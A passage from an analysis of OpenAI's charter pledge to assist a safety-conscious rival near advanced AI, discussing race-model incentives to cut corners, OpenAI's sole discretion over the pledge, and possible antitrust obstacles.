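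If competitors believed this promise, it would directly address the fear of being overtaken. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take risks partly because they value a rival's success less than their own, so a developer committed to helping the winner would have less reason to cut corners. A safety-minded leader could also slow down near the end of the race without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it.

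OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions of its charter's promise have been met. By late 2026 some forecasters expected AI to transform its own development within a year, and Karpf judged Anthropic to be ahead, so meeting the two-year condition no longer seemed unlikely. But OpenAI could deny that Anthropic was close enough, or careful enough, and no outsider has the authority to overrule it. The charter sets no deadline for deciding and no penalty for refusing. Keeping the promise would also mean combining the efforts of two companies that Sacks already accuses of forming a duopoly, so they would probably need the government's permission first.
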